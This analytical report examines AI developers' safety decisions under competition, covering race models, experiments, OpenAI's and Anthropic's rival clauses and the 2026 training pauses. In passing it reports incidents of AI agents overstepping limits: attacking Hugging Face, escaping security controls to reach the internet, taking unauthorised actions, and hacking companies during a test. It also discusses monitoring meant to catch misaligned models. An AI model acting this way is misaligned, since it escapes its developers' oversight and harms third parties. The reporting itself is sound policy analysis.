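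The value r measures only the danger to the developer. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals could do terrible harm while hardly affecting the company that sells it. In that case r may be well below 0.5, and A has little reason to expect B to show restraint. A government could raise r through fines or liability.

Lowering the cost of safety would also help. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, the three thresholds would fall to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.45, and safety would be the best choice at many levels of danger where both companies would be reckless at a cost of 1.

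In an assurance game, A also has to judge how likely B is to stay safe. A should keep its safeguards if it thinks that chance is above about 38% when r = 0.65, or above about 83% when r = 0.6. Two companies that nearly agree about the danger may therefore need very different amounts of reassurance to keep their safeguards.

All this assumes that a safe developer gains nothing when its unsafe rival gets into trouble. In Han and colleagues' 2019 model, customers may also find out that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it for that round, which gives a safe rival the whole market. Suppose the chance of exposure is 50% and there is no other danger. If its rival is unsafe, a developer can expect a payoff of 1.8 from being safe and 1.5 from being unsafe. If its rival is safe, it can expect 1.0 from being safe and 1.2 from being unsafe. Each company therefore does best by doing the opposite of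 the other. So when A predicts B's response to E, it should ask whether a scandal at E would send customers to B or put them off AI products altogether.

### When one disaster ruins everyone

Some disasters would hurt every developer, including the careful ones. Extinction is the extreme case, but Bova and colleagues point out that a complete ban on the technology after an accident could affect the companies' payoffs in the same way.

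Suppose that one disaster ruins both developers, and that a second reckless developer adds no risk. If E is reckless, B can expect 0.6 × (1 − r) by staying safe and 2.0 × (1 − r) by copying E, where r is the probability of disaster. Copying is better unless disaster is certain, because B's safeguards cost it money if there is no disaster and don't protect it if there is one. Even at r = 0.9, copying is worth 0.2, compared with 0.06 for staying safe.

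This is again this report's own calculation, and it depends heavily on the assumption that B adds no risk. If B's model could cause a separate disaster with the same probability, copying would be worth 2.0 × (1 − r)², and B would do better to stay safe if r were above 0.7. In general, with these figures, B does better by copying unless that removes more than 70% of the remaining chance of avoiding disaster.

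A criminal who can already buy E's model may gain little from a similar one from B. But B would add a lot of risk if its model were more capable than E's, if it released the model's weights, or if a court later made E withdraw its product while B's stayed on sale.

The outlook is better before anyone has defected, because B has no reason to cut safety first if E is still safe and r is above 0.583. A shared disaster therefore produces an assurance game at every level of danger above 0.583, but B may need more confidence that E will stay safe. At r = 0.65, B needs to believe the chance of this is above about 75% to stay safe itself, compared with 38% when a disaster ruins only the company that causes it. At r = 0.9, about 16% is enough, because B has so much to lose by causing a disaster that might not otherwise happen.

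### How a big prize changes the prediction

The arithmetic so far covers a single round, but Han and colleagues' full race also has a large prize for whoever finishes first. When that prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way, as in a short race, private and shared interests conflict over a much wider range of conditions.

Two unsafe developers would split the prize just as two safe ones would, but get there s = 1.5 times as fast. The pair is better off being safe only if the chance that an unsafe developer loses everything is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing well, and find that safe behaviour spreads only when the chance of losing everything is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a full prize against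 a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5, while a safe developer wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind a reckless rival in the first round, and the rival goes on to take the prize. Copying works much better in a long race, where regular earnings matter more. This qualifies Askell and colleagues' point that repeated play can make cooperation easier. B will fear retaliation next year only if it expects next year's market to be worth having. If B believes that the first company to automate AI research will win everything, the race is short for B, even if it releases many products along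 the way.

Han and colleagues recommend encouraging unsafe development in some long races with a low risk of disaster because it raises average welfare. That average covers only the developers in the simulation. Even in the variant where the harm from a disaster spreads, it reaches only other participants in the race. A government that also cared about bystanders could not adopt the recommendation without considering harm to them.

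When more than two developers compete in a short race, conflict arises under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which safety spreads by itself. A single reckless developer can take the prize, and a larger group is more likely to include one. If each of A's four rivals independently has a 90% chance of staying safe, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

How often developers cut safety may also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common than when everyone competed with everyone. This is encouraging for a broad industry of large and small firms, but less so for five frontier developers chasing the same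 customers, because they are closer to the case where everyone competes with everyone.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, an online platform, 340 completed the experiment.

Each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and earned the payoffs in Han and colleagues' matrix, with each unit worth two pence. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 if they tied.

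Winners and tied players, but not losers, could then lose everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% treatment therefore faced a 30% risk.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time with both a 90% maximum and a 60% maximum. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with the 90% maximum. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict how they played, though the researchers had expected it to.

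After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from the other two treatments was statistically significant. But the treatments ran at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between treatments were no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

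Theory had predicted a much stronger response to danger. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report the main predictions of the model that accompanies the experiment: 99% Unsafe play in the 10% treatment, 98% in the 60% treatment and 2% in the 90% treatment. (A version with more random behaviour fits the human results better.)

Part of the explanation may be that participants could take small risks. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the prize with a 10% risk of losing everything. It would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. With a 60% maximum, the risk from that one choice would be about 7%. So for someone who chose Unsafe only occasionally, the treatments differed less than the 90% and 60% maximums suggest. A real developer that cuts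 one test from a long list may also see its risk as small.

The most useful result for predicting B is that people responded to their rivals. In the simplest regression that included the previous round, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the other player had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In their preregistered type of regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

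The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. The experiment gives A some reason to expect B to react to what E does, but little reason to assume that whoever is furthest behind will be the most reckless.

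The participants also had little in common with a company's board. They were playing for a few pounds, could not talk to each other, and had no regulators, reputation or staff to worry about. Their recklessness harmed nobody else, whereas harm to others is the main reason to object to E's release. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and warn that their regressions don't show what caused the participants' choices.

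Real companies' choices are hard to interpret, though. Meta's thorough safety report came out in July 2026, within days of SpaceXAI's questionable release, but Meta could easily have been preparing it for months, so the timing doesn't show whether Meta was responding to SpaceXAI. An experiment can avoid this problem, but it has to simplify the situation to do so.

### Language models playing the race

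In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a study in which language models played the same two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

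The models also responded to danger in different ways. This table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models that Pham and colleagues break down by treatment, along with the human figures from the second round on:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
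| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Each figure for the models comes from only ten races. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People varied far more among themselves than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns by grouping similar sequences of play, and people used all eleven. The two Claude models almost always followed one of two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe.

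These figures don't show how safe each model is or how careful its maker is, because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without following the game. The researchers tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may well understand the game better, but this test doesn't establish that.

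Presentation also affected the model's choices. When the researchers gave Qwen a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, though the rules were the same. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story used to describe the race. Some stories changed the model's behaviour, but only when P meant Safe.

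Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which is closer to A's situation. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model showed the steady increase one might expect from Han and colleagues' theory. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

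A company might still want to use language models to rehearse a crisis, with one model playing B and another playing C, but the experiment suggests it should be careful with the results. In some races, the researchers described the executive in charge as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from one extreme to the other raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If A tells a model that B's chief executive is very fond of risk, the simulated B will probably copy E, but A will have learned very little about the real B.

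## Deciding whether to match the rival or keep one's own safeguards

Suppose A has confirmed that E's release is unsafe, suspects that B will copy it, and must decide whether to loosen its own safeguards. A will probably decide better if it set its policy beforehand, when it wasn't under pressure from losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on how they would respond to their rivals, and both have since revised them.

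### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with too little time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with the project and help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

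Keeping this promise would remove one competitor from the race, which usually lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But it wouldn't help anyone deal with E, because it covers only careful projects. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether another project was careful enough and close enough to success. When several companies are within weeks of each other, each can plausibly claim to be as close to success as the others.

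OpenAI once treated the promise as an important part of its structure, listing it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the new principles, published in April 2026, don't mention stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais concludes that the promise is gone. OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn it, since its *Safety* news page still linked to the Charter in November 2026, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

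### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safety rules for models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

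A section headed "Marginal risk" contains a rival clause. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
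3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

These conditions would stop OpenAI from acting on a rumour or using a rival's unsafe cyber model as an excuse for weaker biological safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the first two conditions, and the clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. It also doesn't define a meaningful increase, require notice before the change, or make OpenAI restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

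OpenAI may also have a less visible way to reach the same result. Before a release, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence about their safeguards. The passage describing this review contains none of the rival clause's conditions. On a literal reading, the group could recommend weaker safeguards for a new model because of E's release, and OpenAI would never have to announce the adjustment.

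The clause may not last, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify GPT-6 Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Its safety news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

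OpenAI called for industry-wide limits and common standards on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. That is a problem for OpenAI's rival clause, because the company can hardly confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own if it doesn't know what they are.

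### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to be simpler. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

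Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gives its reasoning in version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July. It argues that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

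The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation. For AI that could help a well-resourced team create new ones, Anthropic plans less than it recommends. It plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

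Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it has made commitments aimed at following them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In June 2026 it also offered to slow down if others verifiably did. It can still choose to pause alone, and it amended its policy in April to make clear that it could do so even when the policy didn't require it (Anthropic, 2026).

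Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have mattered most when competitors were ahead and pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth much.

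People disagree about what developers' promises to delay implied. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be odd if a promise to delay "if needed" lapsed whenever other developers weren't delaying, but accepted that an earlier essay on such commitments had also discussed escape clauses.

The main provisions compare as follows:

| Policy | What the rival does | How the developer responds |
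|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful project comes close to building AGI first | Stops competing and assists it |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards in that area, on four conditions |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.1 | Makes no difference, by Anthropic's later account | Doesn't train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
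| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Follows the industry-wide recommendations | Aims to follow them too; otherwise follows its own plan |

The two current policies differ most when the evidence is poor. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may reduce its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's extra commitments apply only if it is confident that its rivals are careful. If neither company can tell what E is doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay at their full level and Anthropic's extra commitments don't apply. However, Anthropic intends to carry out its own plan whatever E does, while OpenAI's clause doesn't exempt any particular safeguard from being reduced.

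A policy can also take account of rivals without mentioning them, through the way it defines a dangerous capability. If the test is whether a model helps criminals more than the products already on sale, each careless release makes the next model look less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some of their definitions by using a fixed past date for the comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons offers a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could therefore account for rivals in what each threshold compares a model with, as well as in any passage about competitors.

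### The case for matching

Suppose developer E sells a model that can break into hospital computers, and anyone can buy it cheaply. Developer A has an equally capable model that refuses to do this. Of 100 criminals who would like to use A's model, perhaps 98 will use E's instead. A's refusals then prevent very little crime, but they still hinder the security staff trying to find the hospital's weaknesses before the criminals do. E's release has made that work more urgent.

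A's safeguards may even make things worse. If legitimate customers move to E, which doesn't monitor misuse, E gains revenue and influence, and A has less money for safety research. A could loosen its safeguards a little, keep those customers, and still catch some criminals whom E would have ignored. On this view, A should judge its safeguards by the harm they prevent, and they prevent none if they only send people to E.

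A shouldn't dismiss this argument just because it is convenient, since a safeguard that protects nobody isn't worth much. But the argument holds only while E's model can substitute for A's. It would fail if A's model were more capable or if E's went off sale. In the second case, A could tighten its safeguards again, unless it had released its own model's weights.

The argument also covers only some kinds of harm. It works best for misuse, because a criminal who can use one model may not need another. It doesn't work for accidents in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, because A's agents are no less likely to escape if E fails to monitor its own agents.

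Some of the most expensive safeguards are meant to prevent such accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring that uses roughly 20% more computing power when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. Constantin reports that the model that escaped had no such monitoring. A rival that skipped it could train more cheaply, but that would be no reason for OpenAI to skip it too. OpenAI's framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against misaligned models, but its rival clause applies to both. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent OpenAI from cutting safeguards against misaligned models.

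Even for misuse, A may be able to answer the strongest part of the argument without copying E. It could vet more hospitals and security firms, vet them faster, and give them the full model, while still refusing the same requests from the general public. This would help people defend themselves against E's customers. It would also win back some of A's lost business, though not from customers who can't pass the vetting or don't want to wait for it.

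### How small increases add up

The marginal-risk argument has a further weakness when several developers use it in turn. Suppose existing models create a risk of 100 on some scale. Five releases follow, and each adds 20% to whatever risk exists at the time:

| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 3 | 144 | 29 | 173 |
| 4 | 173 | 35 | 207 |
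| 5 | 207 | 41 | 249 |

If five developers each raise the risk by 20% in turn, it reaches about 2.5 times its original level (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Each can truthfully say that it added only 20%, but the fifth adds about twice as much risk as the first because its 20% applies to a higher level. The five increases could take about eight months if each came with a new leading model, since the median record-setting model has led for about seven weeks.

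The total grows unnoticed because each developer treats the risk left by the previous one as normal. If they had all agreed to keep the risk below 150, measured from the original 100, they would have had to stop the third release or require better safeguards for it. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" could work as such a limit, but only if OpenAI measures from a fixed date and adds its adjustments together, neither of which the framework specifies.

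Counting marginal risk can also mislead when the companies' risks don't add together. Suppose all five companies sell identical models, and a criminal needs only one. Each company can say that its own product makes no difference, because withdrawing it alone would protect nobody, yet withdrawing all five would remove the whole risk. The marginal-risk argument may then be right about what A can achieve alone, but it doesn't show that the situation is acceptable, and it gives A a reason to seek an agreement with the others.

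### What a rival clause does to a rival's incentives

With a published rival clause, E knows in advance that A may follow if E cuts safety. This could discourage E, because part of the appeal of cutting safety is being the only company to do so. But A's following punishes E only if it leaves E worse off than when everyone was careful. In the market modelled by Han and colleagues, E loses a sixth of its earnings if A follows, but still earns twice as much as when both are safe, unless cutting safety puts E itself in serious danger.

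Rival clauses could even give some developers an incentive to lower their own safety standards. A company whose clumsy safeguards annoy its customers would gain if no developer had to build safeguards, and lowering its own standard may lead rivals with such clauses to lower theirs.

Other companies will also read a clause that lets company A loosen its safeguards if a rival, company E, releases an unsafe system. If company C expects A to follow E, it has to plan for two careless rivals instead of one, and may loosen its own safeguards before A does. The clause also gives A a reason to judge E harshly, because A saves money if it finds that E's system is unsafe.

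There is still a good case for publishing such a clause. People may not believe a company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, and the company may change its mind when the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. A conditional promise may be easier to keep, and if A is going to respond to E anyway, the public is better off knowing the conditions in advance.

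### Public notice and a floor on safeguards

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any decision to use its rival clause, which lets it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases an unsafe system. This should discourage it from using the clause lightly, because journalists, customers and its own staff will question the decision. The announcement also draws attention to the rival's unsafe system. However, OpenAI could announce the change on the day it happens, when it would be too late for a government or an outside tester to do anything. Every other company with a rival clause would also learn that another developer had lowered its safeguards.

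The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does more to prevent a decline in safeguards. Without it, A could undercut E, E could then undercut A, and so on. If all five developers had this requirement and obeyed it, none of them could start the decline, because each could only follow a developer that had already gone lower. But if a developer like E has no such rule, the others can lower their safeguards almost to E's level, and can follow if E goes lower still.

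A developer can stay more protective than its rival and still have very weak safeguards. Suppose A's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and E's stop 10%. A could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 15% and still be more protective than E. The share of attempts that succeed against A's safeguards would rise from 5% to 85%, a 17-fold increase. The extra harm might be small if everyone making those attempts could already use E's model. Otherwise, only the condition about overall risk would prevent the cut, and A judges whether that condition is met.

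It can also be hard to say which company is more protective. Company A might refuse more of the dangerous requests, while Company E is better at catching repeat offenders. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A promise to stay more protective than a rival is even harder to check if neither company has to show how well its safeguards perform.

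A developer that wants a rival clause could make it much safer. It could require an outside evaluator to confirm that E's model is both unsafe and a real substitute, and publish its reasons some weeks before any change. It could relax only the safeguards against the particular misuse that E's model already makes easy, leave its protections against accidents alone, and set a minimum level of safeguards that doesn't depend on E. It could also measure the total risk from a fixed date and restore its safeguards if E's model improved or was taken off sale. These conditions would make the clause slow and difficult to use, and A would lose some business while it waited, but criminals would gain less if A was wrong about E's model.

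### Trying to pull rivals upwards

A developer that keeps its safeguards may also be able to persuade others to improve theirs. Amodei calls this a race to the top. In passages reproduced by thezvi, he describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

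This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns companies that want to hire the same people, whereas E may not care what safety-minded candidates think. thezvi likes the practice but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race too. If the best safeguards in the industry are still inadequate, persuading everyone to adopt them won't be enough. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would know when that had happened.

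## What it costs to slow down alone

A developer that slows down for safety may lose customers to faster rivals, or its rivals may follow its example. Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed part of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, which provides some evidence about which outcome is more likely. That evidence is hard to interpret because both companies kept releasing products.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

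Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. When it announced the model in April, it called Mythos too dangerous for the public. According to the blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model that same day, so outsiders soon knew it was real. Only Anthropic could say whether Mythos would have been ready to sell in February.

In an October post on X quoted in the blog, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Epoch AI's rankings are consistent with this, since Claude Fable 5 was roughly level with GPT-5.5 Pro when Anthropic released it in June. If Anthropic already had a model that good in February, it could have been well ahead for months. But developers often keep improving a model until they release it, so the June model may have been better than anything Anthropic had in February.

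OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April without a delay like Anthropic's, but it reserved the full cyber capability for vetted customers, perhaps copying Anthropic's caution about access. Sales figures from that summer wouldn't show how much the delay cost Anthropic, partly because the White House intervened after the company released its model, as The Next Web recounts in a timeline of Anthropic's year.

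### Two companies pause training

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company paused because of two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

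Anthropic's pause also slowed its work on products. About 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. These criteria are better than a fixed period because they tie the end of the pause to the problem that caused it, but a rival couldn't see whether the teams had met them.

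In September, another OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI also halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

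Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't on sale, but not whether OpenAI had really stopped a training run. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a different task from checking this, and OpenAI didn't announce any embedded evaluators until November. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a new flagship model in November, so it always had a strong product to offer.

### Anthropic delays its next generation

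On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic would use the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

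Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks of work may produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

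A company that starts pretraining six weeks late won't necessarily release its next model six weeks late, because it can spend the time preparing data and equipment. It can also keep improving the models it already has. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It had planned to start pretraining their successor that month.

Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than moving the date. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These people would otherwise have been making the next model more powerful.

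Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous uses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying this had led to "costly delays". The pause has no end date, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. Since the company updated Fable and Mythos in November, the pause either began after those releases or didn't cover them.

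Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei described the wait as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He called it an experiment that Anthropic might extend, and he would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

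The wait sets research back by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster. After 14 days without it, they are behind by 2.8 days of work at the old speed, which they can make up in about 2.3 days at the new speed. If the new model doubled their speed, they would need seven days to catch up. The setback is therefore small when each new model helps only a little with research, but larger when self-improvement is fast enough to be worrying.

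### Whether outsiders can check a private schedule

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see pretraining start. If a shipment of chips had arrived late, for example, Anthropic could have described the delay as a safety measure. The blog makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the blog points out that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

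The best reply is in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files for investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it publicly on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. In the passage Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic delayed something.

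This is good evidence that the delay was real, but not that safety alone explains its length, since a company can miss a planned start date for several reasons at once. The stated purpose of the delay also seems to have grown. In the passage Tech Trenches describes, the purpose was to protect the weights, but by 30 November it included better alignment.

METR's evaluators at Anthropic may be able to find out more by comparing the actual start of pretraining with the original schedule, if Anthropic wrote that schedule down before it decided on the delay. They could also check a sample of the research done during each 14-day wait.

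Tech Trenches is also suspicious because Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic could hardly have avoided such timing in the autumn of 2026. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and began trading on the stock market on 19 November. Every day between the Opus release and Amodei's essay was within 17 days of one of these events.

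### What Google did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models in two months. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), by the new head of Google DeepMind, announced the first on 30 September, two days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 60% of the cost per task, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. OpenAI might have answered with a newer model, but it had just decided not to release it.

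Google had its own reason for caution. On 18 September, twelve days before it announced Argon, it reported that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Google released Argon in stages, though, starting with trusted cyber defenders, who received a version without the usual cyber guardrails. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google had teams inside and outside the company attack its safeguards, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that Google was opening Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

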